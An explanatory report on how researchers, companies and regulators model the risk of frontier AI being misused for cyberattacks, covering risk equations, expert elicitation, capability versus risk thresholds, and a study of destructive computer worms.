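# Risk models for frontier AI misuse, from model capability to economic damage

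## What a misuse risk model is and the parts it joins

A misuse risk model estimates how much harm people will do with the help of an AI system. It starts with what the system can do, adds estimates of who would use that ability to cause harm and how much it would help them, and ends with an amount of damage, usually in dollars or lives lost per year. The AI systems studied are "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI at the time. Most of the published work concerns cyberattacks.

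Developers need such estimates because their tests don't measure damage. A company will typically test a new model on a set of hacking exercises such as Cybench, which has 40 puzzles of the kind that security specialists solve in competitions. Even if the model solves most of them, the company still doesn't know how many more businesses will lose money to extortion next year, or whether the extra losses will come to a million dollars or ten billion. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from this question and notes that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber abilities might cause harm.

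### From a capability to a loss

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. A *hazard* is a source of risk, here usually a dangerous capability of an AI model, such as finding flaws in software. A hazard does no damage until a *threat actor* uses it. This might be a criminal group seeking ransom or a foreign intelligence service. The actor picks a target and a method, and if the attack works, it causes *harm*, which may be stolen money, a hospital that cannot open its records, or in the worst cases deaths.

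A *risk scenario* is a specific path from hazard to harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) define each of their nine scenarios by an actor, a target and a "vector", or type of attack. In one scenario, organised criminals extort small companies. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a scenario should also include the conditions that must hold beforehand, the intermediate events in causal order, and the points where a barrier might hold or fail. Adding estimates of how often the scenario happens, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does turns it into a *risk model*. On this view, a test score is an input to a risk model, and reading it as the result is a mistake.

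Criminals were attacking companies long before language models existed, so not all of the damage can be attributed to AI. The *baseline risk* is the expected harm from a scenario when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. *Uplift* is how much AI increases an attacker's abilities, number of attempts, chance of success or damage done. The *marginal risk* is the expected harm with AI minus the baseline. People often confuse uplift with marginal risk, but one can be large while the other is small. An AI system that triples the success rate of an attack hardly anyone attempts provides a large uplift but may add little marginal risk, while a slight improvement to a very common and lucrative fraud could cause large losses.

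"Expected" here means the statistical average over many imagined years. An event with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage has an expected harm of $100 million a year, even though nearly every year would pass without any loss.

### The four-factor equation

The cyber report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues has a companion, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Both come from the non-profit SaferAI, and both build on the same equation:

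annual risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Engineers more often write risk with three terms: how often something starts, how likely it is to be completed, and how bad the result is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also uses three, with a single figure for the number of attacks per year. The methodology paper splits that figure into two parts because AI can change each for a different reason. AI can lead people who previously lacked the skill to take up crime, and it can let existing criminals work faster.

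The other two factors can move as well. An attacker with AI help may get past a defence that used to stop them, which raises the probability of success, or may extract a larger ransom, which raises the damage. If the subscript 0 marks the world without AI and 1 the world with it, the marginal risk of one scenario is

(actors₁ × attempts₁ × probability₁ × damage₁) − (actors₀ × attempts₀ × probability₀ × damage₀)

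Because the factors multiply, doubling all four would raise the risk sixteenfold. Writing them out separately also shows assumptions that a single total would hide. For instance, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the volume of attacks and, on some pathways, the success rate, but hold the harm per successful attack fixed in their central calculations. A reader who thinks AI will mainly lead criminals to richer victims can see that the fixed harm is the assumption to dispute.

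The SaferAI cyber report names three kinds of uplift along these lines. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the number of attacks, which is the number of actors times the attempts per actor. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims, for which Murray and colleagues found no simple formula. Across their nine models, none of the four factors was the main driver of the increase, though attempts per actor was never the largest. Most of the values behind that finding came from a language model simulating security experts, and the researchers call their results illustrative, so the finding is better evidence for keeping the factors separate than for any claim about real crime.

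Multiplying the equation's four averages gives the right answer only if the factors do not vary together, and there is some reason to think they do. Newcomers whom AI draws into crime are probably less able than existing criminals, so an increase in the number of actors could lower the average success rate. A modeller who recognises this link can allow for it.

The probability of success usually needs breaking down further, because an attack is a series of steps and the attacker must get through all of them. The rule is

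P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given all earlier steps)

Five steps at 80 percent each give an overall chance of about 33 percent. The rule also shows where AI would help attackers most. Making a step certain to succeed raises their overall chance by about a ninth if they already manage that step nine times in ten, but tenfold if they manage it one time in ten.

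### Trees, panels and simulations

Two kinds of diagram help analysts find the steps. A *fault tree* begins with the bad outcome and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND where every cause is necessary and OR where any one is enough. Probabilities multiply at an AND. At an OR with two independent routes of probability a and b, the combined probability is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Anterola and colleagues use this form for an intruder who can get into a network either by deceiving an employee or through a software flaw. A finished tree shows the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the outcome, which is where a defender would want to spend money. An *event tree* begins with a starting event and follows a series of yes-or-no branches to the possible outcomes. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases a model that can write very convincing fraudulent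 messages. The branches cover whether anyone adapts it for attacks, whether existing defences catch those attacks and, if not, whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Analysts often use the two together, with a fault tree supplying the probability that a particular barrier in the event tree fails.

Analysts then have to put numbers on the branches, many of which have no record to draw on because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The usual substitute is *expert elicitation*, a structured way of getting numerical estimates, and their uncertainty, from specialists. The best-known form is the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, a facilitator sends round a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the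 experts revise. Anonymity keeps the most senior or most talkative person from deciding the result. SaferAI used a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which the experts meet for a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. The process is slow. The cyber team approached 43 specialists, nine of whom agreed to take part, and a single scenario required 50 estimates from each of them. A Delphi study can also cover far more ground in less depth. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts to rate the severity of a range of AI risks and their chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. Both kinds of study produce a considered group opinion, which may still be wrong.

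SaferAI's expert panel used the hacking test as a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign, such as a benchmark score, from which modellers infer a value in the risk model. The experts imagined an AI system that could solve every test problem up to a given difficulty, then estimated what an attacker with full access to it could achieve. An *uplift study* provides more direct evidence through an experiment that compares how people perform a task with and without AI. These studies can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the AI model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes using past uplift studies to train a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. New human trials would be kept for spot checks and for cases where the forecast crosses a set limit.

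*Monte Carlo simulation* combines these uncertain inputs into one uncertain output. The analyst replaces each single number with a range of values, some likelier than others. A computer draws one value for every factor, multiplies them and stores the answer. It repeats this thousands of times, and the stored answers show how widely the total could vary. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would tend to understate the average damage, because people asked for a best guess often give the most likely value, which is well below the average when there is a small chance of enormous damage. In each run, the cyber team drew all the factors from the same expert, so that one person's pessimism about the number of attackers was combined with the same person's pessimism about their skill. The full range of results lets an analyst make claims such as "we are 90 percent confident that expected annual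 damage exceeds $1 billion". The simulation cannot correct bad inputs, and a smooth curve based on nine people's guesses can look more reliable than it is.

### Grading the attackers

Most cyber risk models grade their attackers, because a national intelligence agency will get very different things out of an AI model than a teenager with a laptop will. RAND, an American policy research organisation, devised the common scale in 2024 for a report on preventing the theft of AI models. Its levels are labelled "OC", for operational capacity, and each describes the most that an operation at that level could draw on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions.

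| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attempts |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
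| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The scale grades operations rather than the people behind them, since a leading state can also mount a cheap attack. SaferAI applies it to people by defining an "OC3 actor" as one whose most capable operations reach OC3. That level includes both million-dollar operations and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee who has far less money but already has access. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so the meaning of "AI moves attackers up one level" depends on where they started.

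### Where the approach comes from

Other dangerous industries worked out most of this decades ago. Touzet and colleagues compare five of them: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and military submarines. The nuclear industry did so first. Its older method was deterministic. Engineers chose a short list of severe accidents and showed that the plant would survive each one, without using probabilities. In 1975 the American Reactor Safety Study combined fault trees and event trees to estimate how likely whole sequences of failures were. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later was a series of equipment faults and human errors, which had been hard to foresee with the older method and which the new one suited well.

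All five industries mix the two methods rather than relying on probability alone. Banks estimate the likelihood of losses and also have to pass fixed stress tests. The US Navy's submarine safety programme requires verifiable evidence to certify a vessel and does not accept a probability instead. The closest existing method to the AI work is in cybersecurity, where the Factor Analysis of Information Risk framework already uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate a company's exposure in dollars per year.

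AI risk modellers often quote a safety standard from aviation. US rules require any failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, puts that at about one in a billion per flight hour. Murray and colleagues calculate in their methodology paper that this is one event in 114,155 years of continuous flight. The standard is a *risk threshold*, a stated limit on the likelihood and size of harm itself. AI companies have mostly adopted *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of tested ability at which a developer commits to extra safeguards.

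The figure of one in a billion per flight hour came from a rough calculation. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of one in ten million. Checking every possible fault against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed there were no more than a hundred catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion. The limit therefore applies to each type of failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA says the results in service have been acceptable ever since, but it has never relied on the number alone. It normally rejects a design in which one broken part could bring down the aircraft, whatever the calculation shows.

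The comparison with AI misuse has limits. The FAA reserves its figures for hazards it calls "statistically controllable", which attackers are not, because they adapt. Unlike a worn bolt, a fraudster whose first hundred messages fail will write the next one differently. Touzet and colleagues raise this difficulty and another, which is that an AI model is trained on data and has no list of parts whose failure rates an engineer could look up. They would like guarantees against the worst outcomes as well as probabilities, but accept that nobody can yet provide such guarantees.

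### How much of the chain to estimate

Researchers and companies differ mainly in how much of the chain from capability to damage they try to estimate. SaferAI uses its equation, expert panels and simulations to put a probability or a quantity on every link. Company safety policies mostly assess only the capability and tie safeguards to it. GovAI's study examines one narrow scenario in depth, data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread from computer to computer in 2017. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) identify the stages of an attack that are most expensive for the attacker and measure how much cheaper AI makes them.

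Several disputes apply across these approaches. Estimates of the damage attackers do without AI vary, and every estimate of the damage AI adds depends on them. It is unclear how much of the total risk a few scenarios can represent, or how well a test score predicts what a real criminal would gain from AI. Finding out that a risk model is wrong is hard even for cybercrime, which has many incidents a year, and harder for chemical weapons, about which far less is public.

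## The view that capability thresholds are enough

Most AI companies assess only the early steps in the chain from capability to damage. A company that uses a capability threshold doesn't have to estimate how many criminals would use its model or how much a successful attack would cost.

The case for relying on capability thresholds alone is that people can check capabilities directly. A company can test a model before release, and an outside laboratory can repeat the test. Nobody can observe a probability of harm in that way. Suppose a developer calculates that a new model raises the yearly chance of a major chemical attack by one in ten thousand. A year without an attack would not show whether the estimate was right, ten times too high or ten times too low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds a practical difficulty. Companies know what their models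 can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and society's vulnerabilities, so neither has everything needed for an estimate. A test can also reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, whereas an estimate that relies on past incidents can't be made until some have happened.

### How the if-then rule works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the method in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Its members' policies use two kinds of threshold, one after the other. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without extra safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology. Once a model crosses that threshold, the company adds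 safeguards and considers whether the protected model meets an "acceptable training or deployment threshold". It bases this judgement on the test results, how well it expects the safeguards to work, and how well society could withstand an attack. If the model doesn't meet the second threshold, the company holds it back or stops training it.

Under this rule, a company doesn't have to pay for protection against abilities that no model has yet, and it decides what it will do before there is commercial pressure to do less. But only the capability threshold depends on something like a measurement. The forum offers no scale for how much risk remains, which is the basis for the decision to deploy.

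The approach spread quickly. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities, risk estimates or several other measures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares twelve published policies and treats capability thresholds as a common component.

Capability thresholds are based on qualitative threat scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how companies write these scenarios. Analysts begin with a severe outcome, often taken from history, such as the NotPetya attack or the Morris Worm of 1988. They specify the attacker, the weakness, the techniques and the estimated impact, and set out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps the attacker has to complete. Next they look for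 bottlenecks, the steps where most attackers fail today, and consider whether an AI model could remove one. Finally, they choose tests that measure the relevant ability. The scenario explains why a test matters, but it is not a full risk model because it doesn't estimate how often the attack would happen.

The forum attributes the missing numbers to the lack of failure records for AI, a difficulty that Touzet and colleagues also raise. Koessler and colleagues accept this difficulty but point out that a company that considers only whether a capability *could* cause great harm may set its threshold too strictly, because attackers may have no access to the model or defences may have improved. This approach could also make a threshold too lax, if a modest ability turned out to be useful to very many criminals.

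### What the companies have committed to

By February 2026 the forum's members had largely settled on two cyber dangers. One is a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that carries out an entire attack without human help. Several policies also mention "zero-days", software flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker has a fix. In the table below, the entries for Google, Meta and OpenAI draw on the forum's two reports, and those for Anthropic draw on the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

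| Company | Cyber threshold | What the company compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None in this policy | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Other widely available models, when setting security levels |
| Meta | Automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network; automated discovery and use of critical zero-days before defenders can fix them; widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud | Everything that existing tools, including other frontier models, already make possible |
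| OpenAI | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: does so against hardened targets with novel strategies, or finds zero-days of every severity in many critical systems, without human help | Rivals' releases, which can justify weaker safeguards under set conditions |

Google's wording differs from the others because it refers to expected harm, which already takes likelihood into account. That makes it close to a risk threshold, but without a number. Meta starts from outcomes and uses three risk levels. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta can release a "moderate" model, withholds a "high" one, and stops developing a "critical" one. To count as critical, a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning one that attackers could not carry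 out without it.

Anthropic's policy has changed most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and stopped making that promise unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the chemical and biological protections among the unconditional commitments: automated filters on what users ask and receive, access controls, and security measures.

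The July version has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain existing kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them. It crosses the higher one, which covers novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a similar lower threshold, where a model's meaningful help would let novices create known chemical or biological threats.

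Although the policy has no cyber threshold, Anthropic does assess cyber misuse. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework, required by Californian law, that sorts its models' capabilities into tiers for cyber offence, chemical threats and other risks. The law that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would also require developers to test for offensive cyber operations.

The comparison points in the table matter as much as the thresholds. A company can fix its baseline at some past year or measure each model against what is already available. The forum sees problems with both. A fixed baseline is clear, but a company that keeps to it may fall behind less cautious rivals. A moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which each model adds too little risk to cross a threshold while the total keeps growing. If ten releases each raised expected damage by 5 percent over the previous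 level, the total would rise by 63 percent, though no single release would look alarming. OpenAI sets conditions meant to limit this. It may relax a safeguard after a rival releases a similar model without comparable protection, but only if it confirms that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust whenever an argument about competitors' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

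### Damage figures in company policies and in law

Few of the policies put a number on catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes large-scale economic damage as "tens of billions of dollars". This is close to the threshold in the UK government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it costs tens of billions of pounds or kills more than 1,000 people. OpenAI's framework uses a higher threshold for "severe harm", the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gives no dollar figure, but for novel chemical and biological weapons it takes catastrophe to mean events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

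California's law, SB 53, has a much lower bar. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A thousand separate frauds of $5 million each would cost $5 billion in total but would not meet that definition. The law covers expert-level help with a chemical weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step would therefore fall outside that part of the definition, even though much of the cyber modelling is about such criminals.

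The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

All these figures describe how bad an event would be, but none comes with a numerical limit on how likely the event may be, so they are not risk thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to calculate a probability.

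The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to building risk scenarios, modelling each systemic risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimating the probability and severity of harm. The risks they must cover include cyber offence and chemical weapons. The estimates may be qualitative, however, so ratings such as "likely" and "severe" are enough. Signatories must also define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition, so they have to model the risk but can still base their decisions on capabilities.

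### Limits on the risk itself

Koessler and colleagues think companies should first set an acceptable level of harm, then work out which capabilities would exceed it. For example, a risk threshold might state that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. They call this more principled because it concerns what the public cares about. A capability is a proxy for harm, and a company can choose a poor proxy. Measuring harm in dollars and deaths also lets a company compare different dangers. Without those measures, it might unknowingly tolerate a hundred times more risk from hacking than from chemical weapons. Setting the limit before estimating the risk makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

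Other industries show that such limits are workable but can be arbitrary. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, a common rule is that operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people was one in a million for British transport of dangerous substances and 100,000 times lower, at one in 100 billion, for Swiss fixed installations and tunnels. A limit also means little until its author has settled which scenarios it covers. American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these limits with a single one of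 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total.

Against all this stands the weakness of the estimates. There is little incident data, rare disasters are hard to estimate in any field, and nobody understands very well why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose a division of labour:

1. A company or regulator sets a risk threshold.
2. Analysts build risk models for a few important scenarios.
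3. They use the models to find the level of capability at which the risk would pass the threshold.
4. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company attaches safeguards that should bring the risk back under the limit.

In symbols, let R(c, s) be the estimated risk from a model with capability c and safeguards s, and let T be the risk threshold. The capability threshold is the lowest c at which R(c, no extra safeguards) exceeds T. Adequate safeguards are any s for which R(c, s) is no greater than T. Companies can then base everyday decisions on capability tests, which are easier to carry out than risk estimates, and use the risk estimate to justify the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues still want the risk estimate to inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its board or run further tests.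 They expect risk thresholds to play a larger part if the estimates improve, and they regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set these thresholds, since the people at risk never agreed to a company's choice.

### Thresholds from a network of causes

The proposal doesn't specify how to calculate R. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest a method for cyber misuse in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They criticize company thresholds more harshly than the forum does, arguing that these typically lack any basis in specific threat models and have only weak links to evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the forum's account of careful scenario writing, unless the companies leave most of their scenarios unpublished. Jackson and colleagues also found that Cohere, Naver and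 Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without setting a threshold.

They use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Each node has a table giving the probabilities of its possible values for every combination of its causes' values. In a network for phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages), the nodes might include how convincing the AI's messages are, how well it tailors them to the victim, and how good the defenders' filters are. All three would affect the chance that a victim responds. A test score is evidence about one node, so it affects the final estimate only through that node's connections to the rest of the network.

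Analysts can also use the network to update their estimates as new evidence arrives, whereas a fixed capability threshold stays the same until someone rewrites it. Suppose they put the chance that AI-written messages regularly defeat staff training at 20 percent, and a field trial then produces a result three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent, and the estimates that depend on this probability change too. Analysts can update on real incidents in the same way. Jackson and colleagues describe two that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

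Jackson and colleagues want numerical thresholds so that people can see when a model is approaching one. However, they do not name a figure, and their phishing example illustrates the method without settling how much risk is too much. The shortage of data affects the network too, since someone still has to decide that the trial result was three times as likely rather than twice. The advantage is that this assumption is written down, so others can dispute it.

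### Whether a poor number is worse than none

Capability thresholds don't measure how much safeguards reduce risk, and better testing of the model cannot fix that. If a company's model crosses its cyber threshold and the company adds a filter that blocks nine in ten harmful requests, the model's underlying capability stays the same. How much safer the public is depends on whether a blocked attacker can ask again, whether repeated attempts lead to a ban, how many attackers there are, and whether they can move to another company's model. Testing the model alone does not measure these attempts or how often they succeed, but the company must still decide whether the filter is good enough. According to the forum, OpenAI assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk" and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, but nobody has written down the estimate that "sufficiently"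 and "appropriately" stand in for.

Defenders of the capability approach can argue that a written estimate might do more harm. A board may take "0.4 percent" for a measurement, but it would recognize "we think the safeguards are adequate" as an opinion. Koessler and colleagues share part of this worry, because companies have an incentive to produce low estimates under a risk threshold, and a subjective process gives them plenty of room to do so with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest bringing in outside assessors and having each person estimate a single step of the attack, which makes it harder to manipulate the total.

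This is a good argument against letting a weak estimate decide a release. It is a much weaker one against making the estimate at all, since the company has to judge the remaining risk either way. Some useful comparisons can also survive bad inputs. With the number of attackers and the damage per success unchanged, the four-factor equation gives the share of risk that a safeguard removes as

1 − (attempts with safeguard × success rate with safeguard) ÷ (attempts without × success rate without)

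The two unchanged factors cancel, so an analyst who is wrong about them by a factor of ten still gets the same share. Analysts can use the calculation to show that one safeguard reduces risk more than another, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that also depends on the cancelled factors.

The capability approach also loses some of its advantage as models improve. While a model is clearly below every threshold, a company can argue that the model can't do serious harm and that no estimate of that harm is needed. This argument is harder to make when a model is near a threshold, even if benchmarks reflect real attacks well. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. In its July policy, Anthropic concedes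 that it cannot give much detail in advance about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic has responded by publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. For each threat, the company must analyse the risk left after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic says on its website that these reports "quantify risk", but the policy does not require a number. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the conclusions about misaligned AI in phrases such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely".

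## The view that one narrow scenario should be studied in depth

A company that calls its remaining risk "low" would find it hard to put a number on it, because people can misuse a capable model in many ways and there is little data on most of them. Researchers at GovAI therefore study one severe scenario at a time. They look for an ability that attackers currently lack, suppose that AI provides it, and estimate how much more damage would follow. John Halstead and Luca Righetti did this for data-destroying computer worms in a July 2026 report. Matthew van der Merwe published a companion report on the US power grid the same month, but found no single missing ability in that scenario.

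### Looking for a bottleneck

The approach works best when an attack has a single bottleneck and attackers could manage everything else. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a certain kind of attacker succeeds at four of them nine times in ten but at the fifth only once in a hundred. The overall chance of success is about 0.7 percent. If an AI model made the fifth step certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise to about 66 percent. Now suppose the attacker succeeds at each of the five steps three times in ten. The overall chance is about 0.2 percent, and making any one step certain raises it only to about 0.8 percent. A company that tests its model for one ability therefore learns much more about the risk of the first attack than about the risk of the second.

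Members of the Frontier Model Forum also look for bottlenecks when they write threat scenarios. Halstead and Righetti go further and estimate the economic damage that removing one would cause. They chose worms partly because WannaCry and NotPetya may have been the most expensive cyberattacks ever, and partly because many people would probably release a destructive worm if they could. They also suspected that these people were held back by the lack of one rare ability, which is developing what the report calls an "elite exploit". This is code that remotely takes control of very common software, with high-level access and without the victim doing anything, and that works on more than 10 million systems.

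The estimates are limited to economic losses from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. They exclude espionage, physical damage and political consequences.

### Who would release a worm, and who could

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5, on RAND's scale. Each class has two probabilities. *Capability* is the chance that an actor in the class could create and release a destructive worm within a year. *Willingness* is the chance that at least one actor in the class would do it if able. The chance of an attack from class *i* is

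pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

and the expected damage for the year is

[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. To get the marginal risk, they repeat the calculation with the capabilities attackers would have with AI. They count only the first major attack of the year because it might lead defenders to improve their security or inspire imitators, and they saw no good way to model either effect.

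Halstead and Righetti's baseline model is much smaller than SaferAI's, which required 50 estimates from each expert for a single scenario. Theirs needs 15 probabilities, because they split capability into developing the exploit and doing everything else. They defend this simplicity by citing forecasting research, which suggests that simple models usually do at least as well as complex ones when data is sparse. Extra parameters also give the analyst more choices, and readers can't easily check how much those choices affected the result.

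The model's simplicity creates two weaknesses. It includes the number of attackers in willingness instead of giving it a separate term, which the two researchers say they would now change. They also assume that everyone in a class has the same skill, which fits poorly with the AI advance they study, in which a quarter of OC2 hackers gain a new ability. OC2 contains 10,000 to 100,000 people, so a quarter of them is at least 2,500 hackers. The chance that one of those hackers is willing to attack is not the same as a 25 percent chance that the whole class becomes able to.

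For evidence on willingness, Halstead and Righetti use the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of costly cyberattacks, which includes 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen of them came before 2005, and individual hackers are known or suspected to have written eight of those. Some wanted money, while others seem to have wanted to cause disruption or show off. Most of the worms did not destroy data, but they show that people were willing to release something they couldn't control. Individuals disappeared from the list after software companies introduced email filters and regular security updates.

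Criminal groups and governments have more to lose. In 2008, the Conficker worm spread so widely and attracted so much attention that the criminals behind it found it "too hot to use". North Korea received only about $250,000 in ransom payments from WannaCry, but in targeted thefts its hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. Russia released NotPetya against Ukraine, but it also damaged Russian companies.

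The researchers also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). The table gives the median answers in percent, in the order authors / experts / superforecasters.

| Class | Estimated number | At least one is willing | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | About 1 million | 99 / 90 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
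| OC2 | 10,000–100,000 | 85 / 85 / 99 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 |
| OC3 | 100–1,000 | 4 / 60 / 90 | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 |
| OC4 | 10–50 | 4 / 57 / 18 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 |
| OC5 | About 5 | 3 / 35 / 5 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 |

All three groups agreed that hobbyists and lone professionals are willing but unable, and that the leading states are able. They disagreed about how willing criminal groups and states are, and about how skilled the OC3 and OC4 actors in the middle of the scale are. Individual answers differed even more than the medians. Some experts gave OC4 states a 1 to 5 percent chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while several others put it above 50 percent.

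The disagreement about states changes the baseline considerably. For OC5, the formula gives about a 3 percent chance of attack a year with the authors' medians and about 32 percent with the experts' medians. The historical record is closer to the authors' estimate. Two destructive worms since 2009 have cost at least $1 billion, which GovAI converts to about 13 percent a year for all attackers combined. The expert medians in the table also come from only four people.

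### The evidence from 2017

The best evidence for the bottleneck comes from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools, including elite exploits, that it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to press reports, NSA analysts had needed nearly a year to find the flaw behind the main exploit and write the code for it. After the leak, anyone could use the tools without doing that work. North Korea released WannaCry in May and Russia released NotPetya in June, and both worms used the stolen tools. Johansmeyer's list has no other major worm after 2008.

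The two governments may have lacked such tools, or they may have had their own and preferred to save them for spying, since an exploit loses most of its value once the victims notice it. Using a leaked exploit let them keep their own in reserve. Halstead and Righetti can't tell which explanation is right, but under either, elite exploits were scarce even for states. Russia's hackers had begun work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the stolen tools by February, so the public dates probably make the job look quicker than it was.

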